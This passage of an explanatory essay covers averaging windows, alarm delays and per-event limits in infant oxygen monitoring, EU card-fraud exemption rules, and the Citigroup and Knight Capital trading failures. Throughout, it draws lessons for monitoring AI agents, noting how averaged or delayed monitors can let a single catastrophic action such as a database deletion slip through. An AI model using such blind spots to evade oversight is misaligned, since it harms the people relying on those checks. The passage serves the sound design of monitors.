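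How much a long average hides depends on which drops count. Vagedes and colleagues (2014) reanalysed the recordings of 12 of these infants and found that one formula converts between settings:

new rate = old rate × (new averaging time / old averaging time)^c

They estimated the exponent c separately for each oxygen threshold and each minimum duration. The table shows the effect of increasing the averaging time from 3 seconds to 16, calculated from their exponents for drops below 80%.

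| Shortest drop counted | c | Drops at 16 s for every 100 at 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | −1.081 | 16 |
| 5 s | −0.473 | 45 |
| 10 s | −0.091 | 86 |
| 15 s | 0.042 | 107 |
| 20 s | 0.156 | 130 |
| 30 s | 0.333 | 175 |

The long average removes about five in six drops but increases the number lasting at least 30 seconds by 75%. At the 3-second setting, 96% of drops lasted less than 20 seconds.

An earlier pilot study, *The effect of averaging time on oximetry values in the premature infant* (2010), found the same pattern using two oximeters on each infant. The oximeter with a 2-second average recorded 41 drops shorter than 30 seconds, while the one with a 16-second average recorded 16. For drops longer than 300 seconds, the counts were 20 with the short average and 40 with the long one. The long average also underestimated drops below 70%. But the two devices' measurements of total time in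 each oxygen range agreed, and the difference between their counts of clinically significant drops, 22.3 and 19.4, could be due to chance.

*Observational study on the influence of averaging time on oximetry results* (Vagedes, Dietz and Poets, 2019) added 49 children from a sleep laboratory and counted their drops in oxygen saturation below 90%. Lengthening the averaging time from 3 to 16 seconds cut the number of recorded drops by 72% in the children and 82% in 15 preterm infants, who may be the same infants as in 2013. The measured total burden of low oxygen, which combines the depth of each drop with its duration, fell by 28% in the children and 52% in the infants. The infants had received the same amount of oxygen at both settings, so a doctor relying on the 16-second average would have seen about half the burden that the 3-second average showed.

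### How drops vanish and merge

Both effects follow from how a rolling mean is calculated. Suppose an infant's SpO2 is normally 95%, the alarm limit is 80%, and the oximeter averages 16 one-second readings. A five-second drop to 70% lowers the average only to 87%, and a nine-second drop lowers it only to 81%. Neither sets off the alarm, because averaging dilutes the low readings just as it diluted the database deletion.

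Now suppose the infant has three 10-second drops to 70%, with five seconds of normal oxygen between them. A 3-second average shows three drops of 10 seconds each. A 16-second average falls below 80% at the end of the first drop and stays there because each window over the next half-minute still contains at least ten low readings. The 16-second average therefore shows a single 37-second drop that goes no lower than 78%. In an excerpt from a recording that Vagedes and colleagues (2014) give as an example, a 3-second average shows six drops below 80%, a 10-second average shows three, and a 16-second average shows one.

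Merging several drops into one is less dangerous than erasing a drop, since the alarm still sounds. But it misleads anyone who reads the record later, because three sharp drops may call for different treatment than one long, shallow drop.

### Alarms that nobody acts on

Hospitals accept these losses because bedside monitors produce so many alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) cites earlier studies in which between about 72% and 99% of intensive-care alarms needed no action. Staff who hear needless alarms all day become slower to respond to every alarm. Clinicians call this alarm fatigue, and people who approve a software agent's actions all day can develop a similar habit.

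Görges (2011), in *Signal processing, human factors, and modelling to support bedside care*, reprints a 2009 study by Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow of how staff respond to alarms. An observer spent 200 hours in the rooms of 22 patients on ventilators and logged 1,214 alarms, about six an hour. Qualified staff acted on 23% of the alarms within five minutes. For another 41%, they were present or silenced the alarm from the nursing station, but did nothing more. No qualified staff came for the remaining 36%.

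Staff acted on oximeter alarms less often than average. They acted on about 5% of the 188 they heard, and only 1% led to action on the patient rather than the equipment. They acted on 83% of alarms from infusion pumps, which keep sounding until somebody attends to them.

These categories describe what staff did, and an alarm that nobody answered may still have been real. The study therefore can't show that 77% of the alarms were harmless, and alarm fatigue may have raised the number that staff ignored.

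Half of all the alarms lasted 17 seconds or less. Görges calculates that waiting 14 seconds before sounding an alarm would have removed 51% of the ignored and unanswered alarms, and waiting 19 seconds would have removed 67%. Adding software that recognises routine care, such as washing a patient or clearing an airway, would have cut the ignored and unanswered alarms from 934 to 274. The delay alone accounts for most of that reduction. A 19-second delay would also have silenced any useful alarm that ended within that time, and these percentages don't include those alarms.

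### Averaging the signal or delaying the alarm

Averaging and alarm delays both make staff wait. Averaging changes the reading before the monitor compares it with the limit. An alarm delay leaves the reading unchanged but holds the alarm until the reading has stayed beyond the limit for a set number of seconds.

McClure, Fairchild and colleagues (2016), in *Alarms, oxygen saturations, and SpO2 averaging time in the NICU*, compared longer averaging with an alarm delay on the same data. Their neonatal unit in Virginia had 3.26 million alarms in a year. Oxygen readings caused 79% of them, and 55% of these lasted less than 15 seconds. The researchers then recorded ten very small infants for 24 hours each with a 2-second average and estimated the effect of other settings. A 16-second average would have produced 53% fewer oxygen alarms, but each would have lasted 2.15 times as long on average.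 Since 0.47 × 2.15 is about 1, the total time in alarm would have stayed about the same. Keeping the 2-second average and adding a 15-second delay would have cut alarms by 67%.

The delay removed more alarms and left the readings accurate. Vagedes and colleagues (2014) suggest averaging over about 10 seconds in intensive care, where too many alarms dull the staff's response, and about 3 seconds in sleep studies. The Virginia comparison supports a short averaging time with a delay in both settings, but it is based on ten infants and simulated alarms.

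An alarm with a delay can also miss events. In the example above, a five-second drop would have to reach 47% to bring the 16-second average down to the limit, but with a 15-second delay it would raise no alarm however deep it was. A simple delay also restarts each time the reading recovers, so the infant with three 10-second drops would set off no alarm despite spending 30 of 40 seconds at 70%, whereas averaging over 16 seconds would trigger one. A delay counted in an agent's actions would let a single deletion through, as would a rule that waits for several harmful events.

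The evidence from adults recovering from surgery is less clear. In *Influence of pulse oximeter settings on the frequency of alarms*, Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman (1998) replayed the readings of 200 patients. An alarm limit of 90% produced 1,535 alarms, 830 of them true and 705 from faulty readings. A 6-second delay and a 10-second average each removed almost half of the alarms. An 18-second delay, a 42-second average and a lower limit of 85% each removed about 82%, but the lower limit removed fewer false alarms than the other two. Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman concluded that averaging over roughly 40 seconds might be better than lowering the limit.

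Following that recommendation would remove 82% of the alarms and leave about 276. There were 830 true episodes, so most of them would have had no alarm of their own. Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman also tried the median, the middle value in the window, and found that it reduced alarms as much as the mean did. The median would be worse for detecting a single catastrophic action, because one extreme score among many ordinary ones hardly changes it, however high that score is.

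Neither averaging nor an alarm delay can make up for a badly chosen limit. Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, studied 49 newborns in a Kenyan hospital whose oximeters used an 8-second average and a 15-second delay by default. The devices still logged 565,413 alarms in 16,212 hours. More than half of the alarms were visual only, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. The upper oxygen limit was 96%, which was also the median reading, and half of all readings fell outside the limits. Masabo and colleagues recommend setting limits and delays for each infant.

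### Effects on patients

Fewer alarms should help patients if staff respond better to those that remain, but most of these studies only count alarms. In the randomized trial *Evaluation of the impact of oximeter averaging times on automated FiO2 control*, Janota, Dornakova and colleagues (2023) measured infants' oxygen levels. Ten preterm infants received oxygen from machines that adjusted the supply automatically. Over 272 days of treatment, staff changed the oximeter's averaging time every 12 hours, switching between 2–4, 10 and 16 seconds.

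The infants spent about two thirds of the time in the target range at every setting. The median time below 80% was 6.5% with the shortest average and 4.5% with the longest. This difference doesn't necessarily favour long averages, because the oximeter under test also supplied the result, and a long average hides brief extremes. Janota and colleagues think the setting changed how the machine adjusted the oxygen, because replayed recordings in the Virginia study showed a much smaller effect. They can't rule out that the longer average simply hid the drops, since the recordings from Vagedes's infants showed a fall of similar size. Their unit adopted 10 seconds as its default averaging time.

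*An Evidence Based Approach to Reduce Nuisance Alarms and Alarm Fatigue* (Welch, 2011) reports that Dartmouth's hospital had far fewer emergency calls and transfers to intensive care after it introduced continuous oxygen monitoring with an 80% alarm limit and a 15-second delay. This suggests that monitoring can help patients even with settings that ignore most small drops. How much the delay contributed is unclear, because it was only one part of a surveillance programme.

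Recent work has not filled this gap. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, reviewed 13 publications and found varied benefits and little direct evidence on how well staff monitored patients. *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026) reports that nurses who received a simple reminder responded 15% to 23% faster, but this result concerns nurses rather than patients. A London trial may provide more evidence about patients. Its protocol, *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* (2025), randomly assigns 200 hospital patients to wearable monitors with or without alerts. However, the trial tests the alerts, so it will not settle which averaging time to use.

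Official guidance leaves that choice to hospitals too. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026 for accredited US hospitals, require each hospital to identify its most important alarms and decide who may change their settings, but they don't specify an averaging time or a delay. The Commission's database of voluntarily reported incidents lists 98 alarm-related events between 2009 and 2012, and in 80 of them the patient died.

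### Why a few seconds can be acceptable

A short wait is often reasonable at the bedside because many drops correct themselves. In the Utah study that Görges reprints, 34% of alarms stopped while no staff member was in the room. If a drop continues, a nurse can still clear the airway or give more oxygen after 15 or 20 seconds. That wait is also short compared with the time staff may take to arrive, and they might come sooner if there were fewer needless alarms.

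In *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, Pierson (2009) doubts that a 19-second delay would be safe for every alarm and suggests that an alarm should sound immediately when a patient's heart or breathing stops. Factory engineers made a similar exception when they added a limit on single readings to a chart of averages.

Short drops in oxygen that need no alarm may still matter if they add up. Janota and colleagues cite research that associates repeated low oxygen in extremely preterm infants with later death or disability. A short averaging time keeps those drops in the record, and delaying the alarm can spare staff from unnecessary alerts, but the delay is acceptable only while the patient can still recover.

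## Card payments: rolling fraud rates and limits on each payment

Banks score card payments before approving them, while they can still stop them, because a stolen payment does not correct itself as a drop in a patient's oxygen often does. Averages summarise how a customer usually spends, and in the European Union a provider's average fraud rate helps determine which payments may skip an extra identity check.

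### Scoring one payment

When a customer pays, the shop sends the card number, the amount and some details of the purchase to the bank that issued the card. The bank's software converts this information into numbers called features, and a model trained on past payments uses them to calculate a fraud score. The bank then approves the payment, declines it or asks for more proof of identity while the customer waits.

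*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) describes a compact model of this kind with 14 features, tested on 200,000 synthetic payments. Some features describe the payment itself, such as whether the card's security code matched. Others summarise the recent past: the seconds since the customer's last payment, the number of payments in the past hour and the total spent in the past 24 hours. Two are averages, the merchant's past fraud rates at two levels of detail. All 14 take less than a millisecond to compute, so adding history hardly delays the payment.

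*Interleaved Sequence RNNs for Fraud Detection* (2020) points out that, without such summaries, the tree-based models common in fraud detection can analyse only the current payment. A €450 payment may be routine for one customer and unheard of for another, and the amount alone doesn't show which is the case.

A fraud model can use the average of a customer's past payments without hiding a new one, as long as it also receives the new payment separately. Suppose a customer has made 40 payments of €30 each, and a thief then spends €450. The mean over all 41 payments rises only to about €40, so a monitor that used only the mean would probably miss the theft. A fraud model receives the €30 average and the €450 amount as two features, and the second is 15 times the first. *HARDE* applies a similar method to agents, using the session so far as context for a verdict on one proposed action.

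### How much history to include

Whitrow, Hand and colleagues (2009), in *Transaction aggregation as a strategy for credit card fraud detection*, tested whether aggregating recent payments into summaries improves detection. In two case studies with real data, they compared several types of model on aggregated and single payments and judged the results by cost. Aggregation helped in many circumstances but not all, and the length of the aggregation period made a large difference. It worked particularly well with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and outperformed the other methods, including logistic regression and support vector machines.

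In *Feature engineering strategies for credit card fraud detection*, Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and colleagues (2016) describe software that aggregates a card's payments from the last 24, 60 or 168 hours. It groups them by type, merchant group or country, and computes the number of payments and the total amount in each group. They add that old payments become less useful as spending habits change, and that 101 payments are unlikely to give a model much more information than 100.

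The best period depends on how the thief spends. If a customer normally spends €40 a day, a single theft of €450 raises the 24-hour total from €40 to €490, about twelve times as much, but raises the 168-hour total from €280 to €730, less than three times as much. A thief who instead spends an extra €40 every day for a week doubles both totals by the end of the week. The doubled weekly total is more unusual, since the 24-hour total may double on any busy shopping day. A model can receive both totals, much as a factory can run control charts with several windows at once.

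Correa Bahnsen and colleagues also combined the grouping criteria, for example to count only recent payments of the same type in the same country. A total of zero then shows that the customer has made no similar payment recently, even if their overall spending looks normal.

Averaging the time of day can also mislead. If a customer pays at 11 p.m. and 1 a.m., the arithmetic mean is noon, when the customer never pays. "Feature Engineering Strategies for Credit Card Fraud Detection" instead uses the von Mises distribution, a bell curve wrapped around a circle, to check whether each new payment falls within the customer's usual hours. On real data from a large European card processor, adding this check increased the money saved by an average of 13%.

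*An intelligent payment card fraud detection system* (2024) applied 13 models to public and real payment records and confirmed with a statistical test that aggregated features helped separate fraud from ordinary payments.

A payment history can also mislead a model when a thief made some of the payments. Thieves often test a stolen card with small purchases, which then appear in the record as successful payments. *SR-Fraud* (2026), a system in which a language model allows or blocks payments, is designed to guard against this. The model receives up to 15 recent payments, along with counts for the last 10 and 30 minutes. Its instructions include a warning that a compromised account can have a "deceptively consistent history", and that past payments are context rather than automatic evidence of legitimacy.

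### Counting money instead of mistakes

A model that catches most frauds may still miss most of the stolen money. Correa Bahnsen and colleagues therefore set the cost of a missed fraud equal to the amount of the payment. Flagging a payment costs a fixed sum, c, for examining it and contacting the customer, whether or not it proves fraudulent. They measure a model's performance by

savings = (value of frauds caught − c × number of payments flagged) / value of all frauds

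Suppose there are ten frauds, nine of €20 and one of €450, and c is €5. A model that flags only the nine small frauds catches 90% of the cases but saves 21% of the money, while one that flags only the large fraud catches 10% of the cases and saves 71% of the money.

The same costs imply a different alarm threshold for each payment. If p is the probability of fraud, letting the payment through has an expected cost of p × amount, and flagging it costs c. Flagging is cheaper when

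p > c/amount

If c is €5, a bank should flag a €450 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 1.1%, but a €20 payment only when it exceeds 25%. The bank could not apply this rule using an average of fraud scores, because the average would give both payments the same weight.

One objection is that the rule neglects the small test purchases that precede larger thefts. Correa Bahnsen and colleagues suggest replacing the payment amount with the card's remaining credit. If the customer has €3,000 left, the threshold falls to 0.17% even for a €1 purchase. Remaining credit better reflects what a thief could take next, but using it makes the bank contact far more customers about small payments.

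Banks also have to limit how many honest customers they inconvenience. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) set its alarm threshold to flag about 0.15% of honest payments. The model actually flagged 0.167% of them, which produced 190 false alarms, and caught 1,141 of 4,064 frauds, or 28%. About 86% of its alarms were therefore correct.

That last figure depends on how common fraud is. Fraud made up 3.4% of the test payments, but Correa Bahnsen and colleagues cite datasets where it ranges from 0.005% to 0.5%. Even at 0.5%, a model with the same error rates would catch about 1,400 frauds in a million payments and raise about 1,660 false alarms, so most of its alarms would be false.

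Flagging more payments catches more fraud, but much still goes undetected. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a production test at the payment company Ant International. Two models that screened 2% of payments caught 41% and 42% of frauds. Retraining them with synthetic fraud sequences raised these rates to 44% and 45%. A bank that scores every payment separately can still miss more than half of the frauds, so it also needs a way to limit the loss from each fraud it misses.

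### The EU's rolling fraud rate

EU law sets such limits through its rules on strong customer authentication, an identity check that requires at least two kinds of evidence: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. The check stops many thieves who have only the card details, but it also slows down honest customers. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), whose main provisions have applied since September 2019, therefore lets payment providers skip it in some cases.

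Article 18 allows a provider to skip authentication for a remote payment, such as an online purchase, if three conditions hold together:

- The provider's fraud rate is no higher than a reference rate.
- The payment is no larger than the ceiling that goes with that rate.
- A real-time analysis finds none of six warning signs, which include abnormal spending, an unusual device and an abnormal location.

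The provider must also score each payment using the customer's past spending and other risk factors, so a low fraud rate never exempts a payment from its own check.

Article 19 defines the fraud rate as the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type, over a rolling 90 days. Fraud counts even if the provider later recovers the money. The annex links this rate to the ceiling on each payment and sets stricter rates for bank transfers than for cards. The last column below shows how much fraud each card rate permits in a period with €50 million of payments.

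| Ceiling per payment | Highest card fraud rate | Highest transfer fraud rate | Card fraud permitted in €50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% | €5,000 |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% | €30,000 |
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% | €65,000 |

A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.05%, for example, can skip authentication for card payments up to €250. If its rate rises above 0.13%, it no longer meets the condition for any card payment. Only the provider that applies the exemption needs a low enough rate, according to an answer from the European Banking Authority (EBA). The shop's provider doesn't have to know the fraud rate of the customer's bank.

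### One fraud in a million payments

Suppose a provider handles one million card payments of €50 each in 90 days, worth €50 million in total. Its fraud so far comes to €2,500, a rate of 0.005%, so it may exempt payments up to €500. A thief then makes one payment of €450 that passes the real-time check. The fraud rate rises by

450 / 50,000,000 = 0.0009 percentage points

The new rate is 0.0059%, well below the 0.01% limit, so the provider can carry on as before. Five more such frauds would raise the rate to 0.0104%, above the limit.

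Without a ceiling on each payment, a single fraud of €2,500 would only bring the provider to the fraud-rate limit, and the alarm would come after the money was gone. The amount that can be stolen without exceeding the limit grows with the provider's volume, so for a provider with a hundred times as many payments and the same fraud rate, it would be €250,000. The €500 ceiling limits what a thief can take in one payment without authentication, whatever the provider's volume.

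Restrictions based on the rolling rate also take effect slowly. Under Article 20, a provider that exceeds a reference rate must report this to the authorities immediately, but it does not have to stop using the exemption in that range until it has exceeded the rate for two consecutive quarters. It may start again after one quarter at or below the rate. These periods suit a decision about how well a provider controls fraud overall, but would be far too long for a decision about one payment.

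Averaging can also hide a group of frauds, because Article 19 has each provider calculate one rate for all its remote card payments. Suppose the provider above had no fraud among its million €50 payments, but also handled 10,000 payments of €450, ten of them fraudulent. The fraud rate among the large payments is 0.1%, ten times the reference rate for the €500 ceiling. The overall rate is €4,500 in €54.5 million, or 0.008%, so the provider still qualifies to exempt large payments.

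Authenticated payments can dilute the rate in the same way. The EBA notes in another answer that the overall rate covers both authenticated payments and payments exempted under Articles 13 to 18, so a low rate among authenticated payments can offset a higher rate among exempt ones. Article 21 requires providers to record fraud separately for authenticated payments and for each exemption. Supervisors can use these records to find such differences, but the overall rate still determines the ceiling.

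Under the EU rules, the average fraud rate determines how much leniency is allowed, but separate limits still apply to each payment. Designers of AI agents could similarly let an agent do more without human approval if its rate of harmful actions stayed low for several months, while still requiring every action to pass its own check and stay below a fixed ceiling on damage. That ceiling is harder to set than a payment limit, because a bank knows the amount before it approves a payment, while the damage from a command may be unclear until it runs. Designers might have to limit a rough substitute, such as the number of records one command can delete.

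Regulators can accept a small fraud rate in exchange for faster payments because a bank can refund a stolen €450. But an agent's good record would not make it acceptable to delete a database that has no backup, because that loss cannot be reversed.

### Running totals for small payments

The €500 ceiling applies to each payment, and Article 18 sets no limit on the running total. A thief could therefore make ten payments of €450 without authentication if each one passed the real-time analysis. To catch the theft, the provider would have to recognise the repetition as abnormal spending.

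The exemption for small payments in Article 16 does include such a limit. A payment provider may skip authentication for a remote payment of up to €30 if the customer's earlier remote payments since the last authentication total no more than €100, or if there have been no more than five of them. Both conditions count only earlier payments, so the first allows up to €130 without authentication (€100 plus a further €30) and the second allows up to €180 (six payments of €30).

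Article 11 sets similar rules for contactless payments in shops. Each payment may be up to €50, and the provider can limit either the total of earlier payments to €150 or the number of consecutive payments to five.

Unlike an exponential moving average, these totals don't fade with time. A thief who makes €30 payments a week apart reaches the limit after the same number of payments as one who makes them all in an hour. Only authentication resets the total, so to keep spending the thief has to pass the check that the exemption allowed everyone to skip. Honest customers also reach the limit, but they are asked to prove their identity rather than refused, which makes a low limit easier to tolerate.

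### What the new EU law would change

The thresholds in the 2018 regulation still applied in early December 2026, but a new Payment Services Regulation was close to adoption. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A European Parliament committee approved it on 1 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026), and the final vote was due on 14 December. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it entered into force.

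The text agreed by the two institutions strengthens the check on each payment. In the version from the Council of the EU (2026), the customer's provider must monitor a payment before executing it, and the recipient's provider must do so before releasing the money. A provider that skips this monitoring is liable if the customer loses money. The customer's provider must suspend a payment if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud. An unusual payment is not enough by itself, so a model that only detects departures from past spending would not justify a suspension.

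The agreed text gives the EBA a year from when the regulation enters into force to draft new rules on exemptions, including how to calculate fraud rates. The text itself sets no new figures to replace the old fraud rates and ceilings. The exemptions may depend on the level of fraud risk, the amount, how often a payment recurs, the payment channel and whether the payer is a consumer. A rolling rate with a ceiling would fit these criteria, but the EBA could choose another design.

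Customers could also set their own limits per payment or per period, and the bank could not change these on its own. If a customer raises a limit through an app or by phone, the higher limit takes effect after four hours by default. The Portugal Brief explains that the delay prevents a fraudster from talking a customer into raising the limit and emptying the account at once. The customer may shorten or switch off the delay, but that change is subject to the same delay.

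## Stock trading: one oversized order and millions of small ones

A stockbroker, like a bank, knows the size of a transaction before it goes through. It can refuse an order that is too large, and it can stop trading when the total of its orders gets too high. In 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London entered an instruction that was thousands of times too large, and the limits on single orders stopped only part of it. In 2012 the US broker Knight Capital sent out millions of ordinary-sized orders, and none of its running totals could stop them.

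### Limits on one order and on the total

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for themselves or for customers. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name with no checks, a practice traders called "naked" access.

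The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which explains the rule, describes how a faulty algorithm could send 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. Each order is worth only $6,000, but if nobody notices for two minutes, the algorithm sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million in total. The SEC therefore requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market.

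*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC order that penalised Knight, restates the rule's two financial requirements. The first requires a broker to keep running totals and block orders that exceed "pre-set credit or capital thresholds in the aggregate" for each customer and for the broker itself. The second requires it to block orders that appear to be duplicates, or that exceed price or size limits "on an order-by-order basis or over a short period of time".

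### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The trader used software that builds a basket, a set of orders for all the companies in a share index. It had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth almost $7,700, so the software created 349 orders worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

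The trader then checked a field that normally shows the basket's value. A data feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. This was close enough to the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader didn't check them.

Citigroup's software had two kinds of limit. A hard block cancels an order, and the trader can't override it. A soft block produces a warning that the trader can dismiss. The London desk had these limits for baskets that went to Citigroup's trading algorithms:

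| What the software checked | Soft block | Hard block |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one order | $50 million | $2 billion |
| One order as a share of the stock's average daily trading | 30% | None |
| Value of the whole basket | $100 million | None |

Another hard block cancelled any order for more than 200 million shares. Together, the hard blocks stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. The other 291 orders, worth $196 billion, went to the trading system after the trader dismissed the warnings. The next table shows what happened to the whole basket.

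| Outcome | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day, which is the only reason the trader could still prevent most of them by cancelling the basket about 14 minutes later. By then, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received but 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

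The $2 billion limit let so much of the basket through because it applied to each order separately. The 349 orders averaged $1.27 billion, so if the index had given every company the same weight, no order would have exceeded the limit. Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million three days after the error, but 349 orders just below the new limit would still add up to $87 billion.

A hard block on the whole basket closes this gap. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, and the FCA concluded that such a block would have cancelled every order in the London basket. Citigroup added one in London on 13 May 2022. But because traders can't override a hard block, its limit must be higher than the largest basket they might legitimately trade. A $4 billion limit is 69 times what this trader meant to sell, so it would have let through a basket 50 times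 too large. The desk would have had to rely on limits for each order, or on the trader reading a warning, to catch an error of that size.

### Warnings that a trader can dismiss

At 08:56 a pop-up showed the trader 711 warnings in a single list. Only the first 18 lines were visible, and reading the whole list would have meant scrolling through 40 screens. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, classifies 65 of the warnings as hard blocks. The trader dismissed the other 646 with one click, without scrolling down.

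The warning about the whole basket was at the bottom of the list. It should have shown that the basket was far above the $100 million soft limit, but because of the missing data it displayed only a message that the value could not be found. A second box then showed the total of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Better-designed warnings might have helped, and the FCA criticised Citigroup for putting so many into one pop-up. But the trader also approved the second box, which was short and showed the right total. The soft blocks detected the error but, unlike a hard block, left the decision to the trader, who had just made the mistake and believed the basket was worth $58 million.

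Like nurses with alarm fatigue, traders at Citigroup had reason to expect unimportant warnings. In November 2020, a trader on the Delta One desk, which later made the $444 billion error, closed a pop-up about price limits that pointed to a real fault in the software. The trader explained that such pop-ups often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months earlier, Citigroup's internal auditors had found that managers in its cash equities business didn't monitor how traders overrode soft blocks, including in the same order software, and had warned that erroneous orders could get through as a result.

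### Alerts after the orders went out

Citigroup also had staff to monitor orders in real time. The team responsible for this desk's orders was on leave that morning and had handed monitoring over to another desk at 08:48. Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, the trading system generated 284 alerts, each for an order above $25 million. The covering desk didn't escalate them. When share prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why, even though the alerts were on their own monitoring system.

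A second team watched for disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

The trader discovered the error at 09:07, after opening a system that shows a running total of the desk's overall position. The trader expected the desk to be $1.075 billion long, meaning that it would gain if prices rose, but it was $800 million short and the figure was growing quickly. Cancelling the basket took several attempts and wasn't complete until 09:10:30. UK rules require trading firms to have a "kill" function that cancels all unexecuted orders immediately.

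Automatic controls reacted faster than the staff and suspended 242 orders after trading began, but some were also too loose. One control suspends trading in a stock when its price has moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, and hadn't reviewed it since. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA found that a 5% limit would have suspended more orders and reduced the sales. Citigroup restored that limit four days after the error.

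The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million. Both figures include a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine covers weaknesses in trading controls between April 2018 and May 2022, not just this error.

### Knight Capital's 212 orders

Knight used an automated router that split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When trading began on 1 August, orders meant for the new software activated the old function on that server.

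The old function once counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without testing whether the old function still worked. Without the counter, the function kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the router never received this information.

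In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders produced millions of child orders and more than 4 million trades. Knight traded 397 million shares, or about 100 per trade. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short (sold shares it did not own) $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the disabled function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function there too.

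### Running totals that could not stop trading

The missing share counter would have been the most direct safeguard, because it would have ended each parent order once it was filled. Knight also had a broader total, in an account for trades its systems couldn't match to a customer's order. It had set a $2 million limit on that account, counting purchases and short sales together, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop new orders. The unwanted positions eventually reached $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times the limit. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second.

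Knight also had no system that could automatically block orders based on the whole firm's total exposure. Some trading groups had position limits, but these didn't count orders that were in the market but not yet filled. A fast algorithm can therefore have unfilled orders worth far more than the limit while the counted position is still below it.

Senior staff saw large positions building up in the unmatched account when the market opened. The monitoring screen showed positions after trades were made, but it didn't display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and its figures became inaccurate when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. The SEC notes that some strategies of one Knight trading group shut down when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, so an automatic stop was technically possible.

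Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The rule had applied since 2011, but in its reviews Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

Citigroup had a similar failure in May 2021, a year before the oversized basket. According to the PRA, Citigroup's software began sending about 600 orders a second for one client's trade. An exchange noticed the unusual activity at 14:27, and by the time Citigroup stopped it at 14:45, the software had generated 1,066,493 child orders. Citigroup had switched off a check in its router because another system already performed it. A software bug also disabled the router's checks for duplicate orders, volume and price. Staff received no alert because the alert depended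 on a check that was no longer running.

Regulators keep finding weak controls. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined whether a sample of firms that trade with their own money complied with existing standards. A summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, lists unclear responsibility for trade controls and under-resourced surveillance among the weaknesses. Jakubowski's *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCA warned wholesale banks about failures that had led to unnoticed monitoring gaps and unintended trading positions.

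### How each limit would have worked alone

A limit on the size of single orders would not have stopped Knight's losses. Its trades averaged about 100 shares, so a limit low enough to block them would also have blocked many ordinary customer orders.

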